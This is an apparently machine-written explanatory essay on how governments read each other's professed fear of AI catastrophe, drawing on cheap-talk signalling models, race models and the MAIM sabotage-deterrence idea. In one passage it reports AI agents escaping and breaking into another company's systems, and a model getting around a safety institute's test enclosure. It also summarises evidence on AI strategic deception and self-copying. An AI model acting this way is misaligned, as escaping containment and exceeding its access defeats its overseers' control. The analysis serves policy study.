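# Professed Fear of AI Catastrophe as a Signal Between States

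## What governments say about AI danger and why rivals doubt it

A government professes fear of AI catastrophe when it says publicly that artificial intelligence could cause a very large disaster, whether or not it believes this. Rival governments have to decide how to interpret such warnings, as well as statements by leaders who play the danger down. The decision matters because governments are also competing for economic and military strength through AI. A government could fall behind if it believes a false warning and slows down, or miss its best chance of an agreement if it dismisses a sincere one.

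On 17 July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, official English text, 2026). On 13 September, after several heads of American AI companies had asked for a slower pace, President Donald Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (*Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, AsiaOne, 2026). The next day, he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, ABC News, 2026).

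An American official who reads Xi's sentence can tell that China's leader finds it useful to say this in public, but not whether he is worried. He may be worried, and he may also want to look responsible to the developing countries he was courting, since he used the same speech to promote a new AI organisation in Shanghai and to offer those countries 5,000 training places. Or he may hope that Americans will slow down.

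Outside readers of the speech disagree along these lines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, listed the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. It quoted Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". A critic writing for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, wants people to measure Beijing's safety rhetoric against the safety failures Beijing has left unresolved. The commentary in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from Stanford's DigiChina project, seems the most careful of these readings. It identifies the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, and finds it unclear whether China's leaders share AI safety researchers' worry.

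A Chinese official has the same trouble interpreting Trump. He may think the danger is fictional, he may be hiding his worry from a competitor, or he may have been addressing American voters a few weeks before an election. Twelve days after the "hoax" post, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement is evidence against the view that Trump expected nothing to go wrong, but he may have expected hacks and accidents without expecting a takeover.

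### Three terms

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so a chatbot that threatens a user does not qualify. It also reports that specialists disagree widely about the risk. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

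*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems at a given time. In the autumn of 2026, American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI held the lead, with Chinese developers close behind. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan analysis that places two Chinese models from that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, near the American frontier. The systems that people most fear losing control of are therefore also the ones that determine who is ahead.

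*Export controls* are government rules that stop companies from selling certain goods to certain countries. Developers train frontier AI on large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These controls affect how Beijing interprets American warnings. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington to keep the restrictions. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that he wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote Chinese use of data centres outside China.

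### Belief, danger and slowing down

People debating AI in public often conflate three claims, any one of which can be true while the other two are false. "We believe AI is dangerous" is about what the speaker believes, "AI is dangerous" is about the world, and "We will slow down" is about what the speaker will do.

A cabinet could sincerely fear a technology that turns out to be harmless, and still build it at full speed because it expects its rivals to do so. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, reasons similarly in a blog post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He expects AI to match his own skill within a year and fears a future in which a few companies hold most of the resources, but he keeps working because other companies' models would advance without him. Liu does not speak for a government, and his worry is not loss of control, but a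 frightened minister could reason the same way.

AI could be escaping human control while a government believes the danger is a hoax. A government could also restrict AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. AsiaOne describes Americans of both parties objecting to data centres because of concerns about farmland, water and electricity bills. A government that gave in to them would slow its AI industry without being afraid of AI.

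The evidence on the second claim leaves room for more than one reasonable belief. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. Most of the properties had some supporting evidence, but mainly from artificial tests that may not carry over to real use. The review covers systems up to mid-2025, and events have since added to the case for worry. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents escaped in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and in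 August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the British AI Security Institute's test enclosure. Well-informed people can still differ widely in how much this evidence alarms them, so a rival cannot conclude that Xi or Trump is pretending merely because it reads the science differently.

Xi's speech shows that a leader can make the first claim without the third. He professed concern but did not promise a slowdown. He praised an industry worth at least one trillion yuan and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability".

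### Four cases

Setting a government's public words against its private belief gives four possibilities.

| | Privately worried | Privately not worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Publicly afraid** | Sincere fear | Feigned fear |
| **Publicly confident** | Feigned confidence | Sincere confidence |

A government feigns fear when it professes more fear of AI than it has, usually to slow a rival. It feigns confidence when it claims more confidence than it has that AI is safe or under control, usually to deter or discourage a rival. Both are matters of degree. A president who privately puts the chance of disaster at one in fifty but talks as if it were one in two is feigning fear, even though he has some. The listener can see which row of the table a statement belongs in (Xi's in the upper, Trump's in the lower) but has to work out the column, which depends on what the government believes.

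A speaker who profits from a warning about AI may still believe it. Chinese state media treated the fear in Amodei's essay as feigned because he stood to profit from it. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his forecast that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, and cites an expert who concluded that commercial interest lay behind them. The forecast is good evidence that Amodei wanted an advantage for the United States, but it does little to show that he did not fear AI. Someone who thinks the technology is dangerous, and that his own country would handle it better, has good reason to want both slower development and a longer lead.

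Governments, too, can mean what they say and still say it for advantage. Directly after his sentence on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He may well have meant both sentences, but the second reads like a complaint about American chip controls.

### Who speaks for a state

"What Beijing believes" is shorthand for what the people who set policy there believe, and their own words are the most direct evidence of that. But a leader's prepared speech is usually more deliberate than remarks made between golf shots. Officials presumably weighed each phrase of Xi's text before the state news agency published it. On 13 September alone, Trump told reporters that the feared things would not happen, conceded that "we can put guardrails", and later insisted "I'm not downplaying", so a rival could only guess which of these statements represented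 the American position.

Ministries speak with authority on the matters they handle. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei by condemning "fearmongering", but this official reply to a foreigner's proposal reveals little about how the ministry rates the danger. A regulator's statements can be more informative, because companies at home have to act on them. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk.

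The meaning of a security service's warning about AI depends on what the service fears. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The fear he expressed is of AI in American hands, which is a reason for China to catch up. Fear of AI that nobody controls would be a reason to slow down, so a reader who counts both as "China is worried about AI" will misread the warning.

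Congressional leaders complicate the American position because they can shape laws but do not speak for the president. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", and the leading House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted to slow AI down.

State media and company heads speak less directly for governments. Editorials in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, are a fair guide to what Beijing is content to have in print, but they are not statements of policy. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) summarises an editorial that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said he aimed to preserve Washington's hegemony. Yet Amodei speaks for Anthropic, not the US government. Trump had rejected his plea, and the Pentagon had tried to label his company a security risk. A company head's warning can be valuable evidence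 about the technology, since he sees it from the inside, but it is weak evidence about what his government believes.

### The vocabulary of signalling

Suppose two neighbours fish on a frozen lake that has one good spot. One morning the first neighbour says that the ice is too thin to walk on. He may be afraid of drowning, or he may want the spot to himself. Economists and political scientists use the word *type* for what he privately believes or wants, which the other neighbour cannot observe directly.

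The neighbour's warning is *cheap talk*, a statement a speaker can make without giving anything up or committing to anything. A frightened man and a greedy man would both give it. When all types of speaker behave alike, they *pool*, and the listener can't learn which type he is hearing. Cheap talk can still be informative. If the neighbour had no interest in fishing, his word would probably be enough, and game theorists have formal models of when it should be.

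Now suppose he stays ashore all day, in plain view, while the fish are biting. The frightened man gives up little, because he did not want to go out on that ice anyway. The greedy man would give up what he lied to get. Staying ashore is then a *costly signal*, an action that reveals the type because another type would lose too much by taking it. The types *separate*, meaning that they behave differently and the second neighbour can tell them apart by watching. This works only because the greedy man has more to lose by staying ashore. On a day when nothing is biting, the greedy man can stay home too, so staying off the ice does not show which type a man is.

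By this standard both statements from 2026 look like cheap talk. Chinese leaders would say that humans must stay in charge if they feared losing control of AI, but they would also say it if they were unworried and wanted goodwill abroad or slower American AI development. A president might call the danger a hoax either because he thought it was imaginary or because he was worried but thought that admitting it would help China.

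Suspicion can go further and lead listeners to see the same motive behind opposite statements. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed in September 2026 had heard American company heads say "slow down" and American officials say there could be no moratorium, and they took both as attempts to contain China. The speakers had not pooled, since they said opposite things, but the listeners had already settled on the motive, so no choice of words could have changed their minds. An actual slowdown might, but one of the experts, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants the others to slow while it keeps going.

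## Working out what a government gains by sounding afraid or confident

Before deciding whether a rival means what it says, a government can ask what the rival would gain if others believed it. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why honest communication between states fails even when their leaders are rational. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both should prefer to split the money peacefully. But if each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could settle the disagreement by comparing what they know about their armies, but each has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and each would get a better deal by exaggerating.

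Listeners know this, so they discount true warnings along with bluffs. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He was telling the truth, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed few minds in Berlin. States can also have reasons to hide their strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. Japan knew much more about both armies, but revealing war plans usually makes them less useful.

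An AI power has private information about how capable its unreleased systems are, how well its engineers can control them and how worried its leaders are. In Fearon's account, states mostly gain by looking stronger or more determined than they are. With AI, a government may gain by exaggerating its fear or by hiding it, depending on whether it is ahead and what it expects its rival to do next.

### The leader, the laggard and a six-month pause

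Suppose two countries advance in AI at the same speed and one leads by twelve months, so its rival needs a year to build what the leader has now. If the leader stops for six months and the rival carries on, the lead shrinks to six months. If both stop, it stays at twelve. If only the rival stops, the lead grows to eighteen.

The laggard therefore has a reason to feign fear. If it frightened the leader into stopping alone, it would close half the gap without building anything faster. It would gain just as much by secretly breaking a joint pause. But it would have trouble frightening the leader, whose engineers work with more advanced systems and can compare an alarming claim with what they see.

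The leader has more reason to ask for a pause that both sides keep. It may sincerely want time for safety research, but the pause would also freeze its lead. The value of that freeze depends on whether the lead was shrinking or growing. If the laggard was gaining one month on the leader every two months, six more months of racing would have cut the lead from twelve months to nine, so a six-month joint pause would preserve three months of the lead. If the lead was growing, the leader would give up further gains by pausing, and its request would be harder to dismiss as a trick.

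The laggard could reply by proposing a ceiling that bars both countries from building anything more capable than the leader's current systems. The laggard would reach that ceiling after a year, and the lead would disappear. Two equally frightened governments could each propose the kind of restraint that suits them and see the other's proposal as a sign of bad faith, much as Chinese state media saw Amodei's.

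| Statement | Possible gain if the rival believes it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader professes fear** | The laggard slows down, or accepts a joint pause that preserves the lead | The laggard expects the leader to hesitate and speeds up |
| **Laggard professes fear** | The leader slows down and the lead shrinks | The leader offers a joint pause, and the laggard must accept it or look insincere |
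| **Leader professes confidence** | The laggard gives up hope that the leader will stop, and may compete less | The laggard fears domination and races harder or tries sabotage |
| **Laggard professes confidence** | Investors and partners stay, and the leader has a weaker case for a freeze | The leader sees no partner for an agreement and carries on |

### Why a worried government might sound confident

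A government that leads in AI and admits to being worried gives its rival hope that it will stop. If the leader says everything is under control, the rival has to plan for a race in which the leader never slows down. A rival with little chance of coming first might then decide to spend its money on using AI well and leave frontier development to others.

Money and alliances are further reasons to sound confident. Frontier AI requires huge investments, and investors who hear a government warn that AI could escape control will expect it to restrict AI. Allies who rely on that government's country for AI may start looking for another supplier, perhaps the rival. A finance minister could therefore want a reassuring speech even if the president's scientific advisers were alarmed.

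However, a government will find it harder to retract confidence than to express it. If it has spent years insisting that its AI is under control, it will have trouble persuading anyone that it suddenly needs an emergency pause.

### When the rival can resort to sabotage

A government might also sound confident because it is afraid of an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply. Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Knowing this, states should hesitate to make such a bid.

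The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers might then secretly spoil the training of its AI systems, and if that failed, open cyberattacks could hit the cooling or power supply of its data centres. Missile strikes on the data centres would come later, and wider hostilities last. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because data centres are easy to attack and burying them would take years and cost enormous sums.

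In their account, the rival feels threatened if the leading state loses control of its AI, and also if it keeps control of a very powerful one. A leader that says it is afraid of its own project therefore gives the rival a reason to attack. Saying that it has superintelligence firmly under control removes that reason but gives the rival another. The safest message for the leader is that its AI is both well controlled and unimpressive. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a state that feared sabotage would rationally spread false information to make its progress look smaller.

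When a laggard says that a rival's AI project terrifies it, it may be warning that it intends to act. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, because the threat of sabotage deters only rivals that expect it. A laggard with little fear of losing control of AI could still profess that fear to make its threat more believable or to justify an attack to other countries. If it has always called AI safe, it can still object to being dominated, but it would struggle to claim that it destroyed a data centre to protect humanity.

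A state leading in AI would not make its rival feel safe by proving that it fears the technology. The state could be terrified of losing control of AI and still intend to dominate its rival if it kept control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's approach to a leading state that is about to gain a decisive advantage. That state privately knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, and the rival must decide whether to attack before it finds out.

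MAIM may work less well than its proponents hope. AI Frontiers argues that states cannot observe one another's progress reliably. Counting chips and data centres misses better algorithms, which is partly why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, Washington might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could only deter one another with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Despite these good reasons to doubt that MAIM would keep the peace, officials who merely think sabotage is possible already have a reason to choose their words with it in mind, and they have more room to mislead when spies cannot tell how far a project has got.

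### What formal models of the race predict

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each starts with a certain capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety. That effort reduces its performance in the race by the same amount. The better performer is more likely to win, and "decisiveness" measures how much a small lead improves its chances. The winner deploys the technology. The less effort it put into safety, the more likely a disaster, which harms both states equally. "Enmity" measures how much a state loses if its rival wins and avoids disaster.

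Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. Public information makes the race safer when the states discover that they are far apart in capability, because they then compete less, but more dangerous when they discover that they are close, because both then cut corners. Overall, public information was riskier than private information only in highly decisive races.

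The arithmetic is simplest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both capabilities are public. The leader's investment in safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, then equals its capability lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9 and a lead of 0.9, the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster. If its lead is only 0.45, its safety investment falls to 0.5, and so does the chance of avoiding disaster. The model does not measure leads in months, but it suggests that a frightened leader could reasonably refuse to pause alone, as in the earlier example, because halving its lead could leave it in a more dangerous race.

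The model also suggests that a state that is far ahead should prove it. An unproven boast leaves the rival uncertain, and a rival that thinks it is behind may take more risks to catch up, as the United States did after Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles. But both states in the model agree on how safety investment affects the chance of disaster, so the model is more useful for understanding lies about capability than lies about fear.

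Other models differ on whether frightening a rival would slow it down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, pause and restart. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the most capable AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, unrestricted racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one would do better by changing course on its own.

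In this model, a government that convinced its rival of a serious danger might slow that rival down. But the leader may have to give up its lead, pausing while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

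*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its "suicide region", competitors deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it on average, and a higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger. The conclusions probably differ because the winner in this model takes nearly everything, so competitors gain little by waiting, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits throughout and can resume after a pause. A rival that believes the winner will take nearly everything may therefore react badly to a frightening speech, concluding that if AI is powerful enough to overwhelm humanity, it is also powerful enough to overwhelm the rival's enemies.

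### Why a frightened government may keep racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence, but one of its examples explains why a frightened government might join one. The paper assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control, they will build it, because 10 percent is less than 20.

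These leaders are sincere when they say that their own project might end in catastrophe. With the same fear, they would stop if they put the chance of China building it at 5 percent. They would also stop if they considered loss of control more than 2.25 times as bad as domination, assuming that a Chinese project would run the same 10 percent risk. An observer who sees the United States racing cannot tell which of these judgements led it to race, so the race is weak evidence that American warnings are false.

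Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think cooperation is realistic, because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back exceeds one in nine. A smaller reward for joint restraint would raise that threshold, but a frightened government could still stop racing if it came to trust its rival more, without becoming any more afraid.

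Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are less hopeful, largely because they assume that one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Restraint can make the outcome safer but cannot prevent AGI. They found that when the perceived costs exceed the benefits of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, but countries may still accelerate. So a government's choice may depend on whether it thinks joint restraint can stop the technology, as well as on how much it fears the technology.

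Companies face a similar problem. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that once enough firms are competing, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that drops out still suffers if another causes a catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The article suggests that this could explain why company heads who warn about AI still invest billions in it. Governments care about more than profit, but they too would suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else's AI.

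Rivalry can also change how much danger a government accepts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with a possible AI race, in which they expect that officials afraid of falling behind could tolerate a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI.

Two governments might believe each other's warnings and still race. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on Fearon's other explanation for war, that states cannot always make binding promises. Each government may accept that the other is afraid today but doubt that it will keep a pause once it sees a chance to win. Racing would be much stronger evidence of insincerity if the rival had verifiably stopped. The American leaders in Katzke and Futerman's example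 would then face a 10 percent chance of disaster if they built superintelligence and almost no danger from China if they did not.

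## Deciding whether words alone can be believed

Governments can still race when they believe each other's warnings, but many warnings are not believed in the first place. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more, has something to gain and can prove nothing. They found that this "cheap talk" can credibly convey which of a few ranges the truth falls in, but nothing more precise.

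### A sender that wants too much caution

Suppose government A knows how dangerous AI is, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). Government B knows only that every level is equally likely. B chooses how far to restrain its own AI development, also from 0 to 1, and wants its restraint to equal the danger. A wants B's restraint to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, called A's bias, which B knows. If the bias is 0.1 and the danger is 0.5, the best level of restraint is 0.5 for B and 0.6 for A. Each government's loss is the square of the gap between B's actual restraint and the level that is best for that government.

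B cannot take A's figures literally. If it did, A would report 0.6 when the danger was 0.5. B would learn to subtract 0.1, A would start adding 0.2, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

B can believe a cruder message. Suppose A says only "low", for a danger below 0.3, or "high", for anything above it. On hearing "low", B chooses a restraint level of 0.15, the middle of that range. On hearing "high", it chooses 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, A wants B to choose 0.4. Saying "low" would get 0.25 too little restraint and saying "high" would get 0.25 too much, so A is indifferent between them. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "low". At a danger of 0.25, for example, it wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. Above 0.3 it prefers to say "high", so it never gains by lying.

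At the boundary, A's preferred restraint must lie halfway between B's two responses. If the boundary is x, the responses are x/2 and (1 + x)/2, and the halfway point is x/2 + 1/4. A wants x + b, where b is its bias, so x = 1/2 − 2b. A bias of 0.1 puts the boundary at 0.3. A bias of 0.25 puts it at 0, leaving no "low" range. At that bias or above, A would say "high" even about harmless AI, so B ignores the message and chooses 0.5, as it would have without one.

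A cannot use three messages if the bias is 0.1. Wolitzky (2024) derives in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 in this case. Two ranges with widths of 0.3 and 0.7 fit on the scale, but three would need a total width of more than 1.2. If the bias were only 0.05, three ranges would fit, with boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47.

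A's reassurance changes B's behavior more than its warning does. "Low" moves B's restraint from 0.5 down to 0.15, while "high" moves it only up to 0.65. A government that knows the danger is 0.95 gets the same response as one that knows it is 0.35, and stronger wording won't help, because the less frightened government would use it too. Both sides lose from this imprecision. With two messages, B's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if A says nothing and zero if B could see the truth. A's average loss is always B's plus a constant, so A would also be better off if B could see the truth, which is why a sincere government may choose to send a costly signal.

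The bias can also run the other way. A may sell AI systems to B, or fear that a frightened B would press for a treaty, and so want B's restraint to be 0.1 lower than the danger warrants. The boundary then moves to 0.7, and B responds with restraint of 0.35 or 0.85. The warning is now the more precise message, because A would rather not give it. People reason the same way when they trust an admission that hurts the person making it.

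### What the simple model leaves out

In the model, A's bias is constant, and A wants B to relax when AI is safe. But a laggard may want the leader to stop whether or not AI is dangerous. It would then have the same reason to sound afraid in every case, and Wolitzky gives this as an example in which no talk is informative. So B probably learns most by working out whether A would still want B to slow down if AI were harmless. How much A stands to gain is less important, since a sincere speaker can profit too.

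Even a speaker with a fixed aim may be believable when it compares two things. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants only to sell one of them, no matter which. The buyer has no reason to believe praise for either good but can believe the seller about which is better. This comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a government might be believable about whether self-improving AI is more dangerous than AI-controlled weapons if it would be equally pleased to see its rival restrict either. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust. If the government slightly preferred one restriction, that preference could decide what it said.

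A conversation can also work slightly better than a speech. For a bias of 0.1, Krishna and Morgan found a method that improves on the two messages, and Wolitzky also sets it out. A begins by saying whether the danger is above 0.2. If it is, the two governments hold a lottery that neither controls, which gives A a 5/9 chance to say whether the danger is also above 0.4. Otherwise, B has to act on the first answer and chooses 0.6, which is far more restraint than A wants if it knows the danger is barely above 0.2. This risk keeps A honest in the first round. B's average squared error falls from 0.031 to 0.030. Governments don't hold such lotteries, but a first meeting that may or may not lead to another has a similar effect. The tiny gain is a reason not to expect too much from longer talks if the two sides' interests stay the same.

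### When the listener does not know the speaker's bias

B may not know which way A is biased, since an AI power can gain by sounding either afraid or confident. Talk can still be informative. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that hiding an adviser's bias often makes communication more precise. If advisers are biased in different directions, this sometimes holds for every kind of adviser.

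Suppose, in the example above, that A is equally likely to want 0.1 too much restraint or 0.1 too little, and B doesn't know which. A again says "low" or "high". If A wants more restraint, it says "high" whenever the danger is above 0.4, and if it wants less, only when the danger is above 0.6. B responds with 0.26 or 0.74, and its average squared error is 0.026, lower than when it knew the bias. When B knew that A wanted caution, the "high" range had to be very wide to keep A honest. With opposite biases equally likely, the ranges can be balanced. Talk remains slightly informative even if the bias is 0.25 in an unknown direction, although it would be useless if B knew the direction.

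This is less comforting for a government that has to judge one statement, because exaggeration and understatement offset each other only on average, and B is listening to a single A with a single bias. The benefit also depends on B having an open mind, which the Chinese experts who interpreted every American statement as containment did not have. Proof does not completely solve the problem either. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) found that some experts can fully manipulate a listener who is unsure of their bias, even when the information they disclose is verifiable.

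### Frightening one's own country

A government that warns its rival in public also warns its own voters, investors and generals. Voters may demand restrictions, investors may sell, and generals may question buying the technology. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed that a second audience can make a claim believable or make it uninformative.

In their model there are two possible states of the world, and each audience acts on what it believes. What matters is how much the speaker gains when an audience believes the truth and not the opposite. A negative number means that the speaker would rather deceive that audience. Suppose a government would always like its rival to be afraid and its own investors to be calm:

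| Gain from being believed when telling the truth | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **With the rival** | +3 | −3 |
| **With investors at home** | −1 | +5 |
| **With both, in public** | +2 | +2 |

Neither the rival nor investors should believe what this government tells them in private. It would tell the rival that AI is dangerous even if it were safe, and tell investors that AI is safe even if it were dangerous. A public statement is credible because the totals are positive in both columns. If AI is safe, for example, the government would lose more by scaring investors than it would gain by scaring the rival. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In one-sided discipline, the speaker would be honest with one audience even in private, and its incentive to be honest with that audience outweighs its incentive to deceive the other.

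With different stakes, the second audience makes the message uninformative. Suppose two governments both dread a catastrophe and would each gain 2 by telling each other the truth in private, whatever it was. If one of them would lose 5 by frightening its investors, it would be 3 worse off for admitting a danger in public. It would reassure everyone regardless of what it knew, and its rival would learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest that summit negotiations held entirely in public might leave "only vacuous posturing". A rival should therefore be slow to infer from a confident public speech that the speaker would say the same in private.

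*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) combines the two approaches by adding a second listener to Crawford and Sobel's model. In its main examples, a speaker addressing both listeners in public behaves as if it faced one listener and had the average of its two biases. A government that wants its rival to be 0.5 too cautious and its own companies to be 0.5 too bold has an average bias of zero, so it could reveal the danger exactly in public, though neither audience could believe it in private. If it had no bias towards its own companies, the average would be 0.25 and its public statements would be worthless. It would then tell its companies the truth in private, and the rival might learn more by spying on those briefings than from any public speech.

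The idea has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding an audience changed what senders communicated, and that more information got through in games where the theory allows honest talk. However, heads of government may not behave like laboratory subjects.

A home audience can deter a government from faking fear of AI only if it hears the warning. A government with tight control of its press could frighten foreigners in one speech and reassure its own public in another. The audience also has to react in a way the government dislikes. If voters and generals respond to fear of AI by demanding more AI, to stay ahead of whoever might misuse it, a government that wants to race loses nothing at home by sounding afraid. Fear of a rival's AI is more likely to have this effect than fear of losing control of AI, so a public warning about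 loss of control is somewhat more believable.

Silence is hard to interpret too. If the rival is already cautious and investors are already calm, the government in the table does better by saying nothing. It would keep 3 if AI were dangerous or 5 if AI were safe, but would get 2 by telling the truth. A government may therefore avoid the subject because it likes what each audience already believes.

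### The case for listening to diplomats

Diplomats would not expect talk between rivals to be nearly worthless. In *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, the political scientist Robert Trager (2016) reports that about half of the inferences in British foreign policy documents between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters. This shows that experienced officials relied on conversation, but not that they interpreted it correctly. Officials in Berlin misinterpreted diplomatic conversations in July 1914.

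Talk may work because states want to be believed next time. Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk in a game that repeats indefinitely. A state caught bluffing is less able to communicate for a while, and so less likely to get what it wants. States therefore save their threats for disputes that matter to them, which makes the threats informative. They still bluff when an issue is important enough to risk getting caught but not to fight over.

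Trager points out that the result depends on what states expect of one another. In Sartori's model, a state caught bluffing regains its credibility with time. If it could do so only by carrying out a threat, the honest equilibrium would not exist. Honesty also does not always bring peace, because states with a reputation to protect will fight over more issues.

Sartori's argument is weakest when the stakes of AI are highest, because AI might then settle the rivalry before the rival can punish a lie. Suppose a government could gain 10 by exaggerating its fear, and its reputation for honesty is worth 100 over the coming decades. If there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will expose the lie and still be able to punish it, the expected loss is 50 and the government does better to be honest. If the prospect of AI settling the rivalry first reduces that chance to 5 percent, the expected loss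 is only 5 and the government does better to lie.

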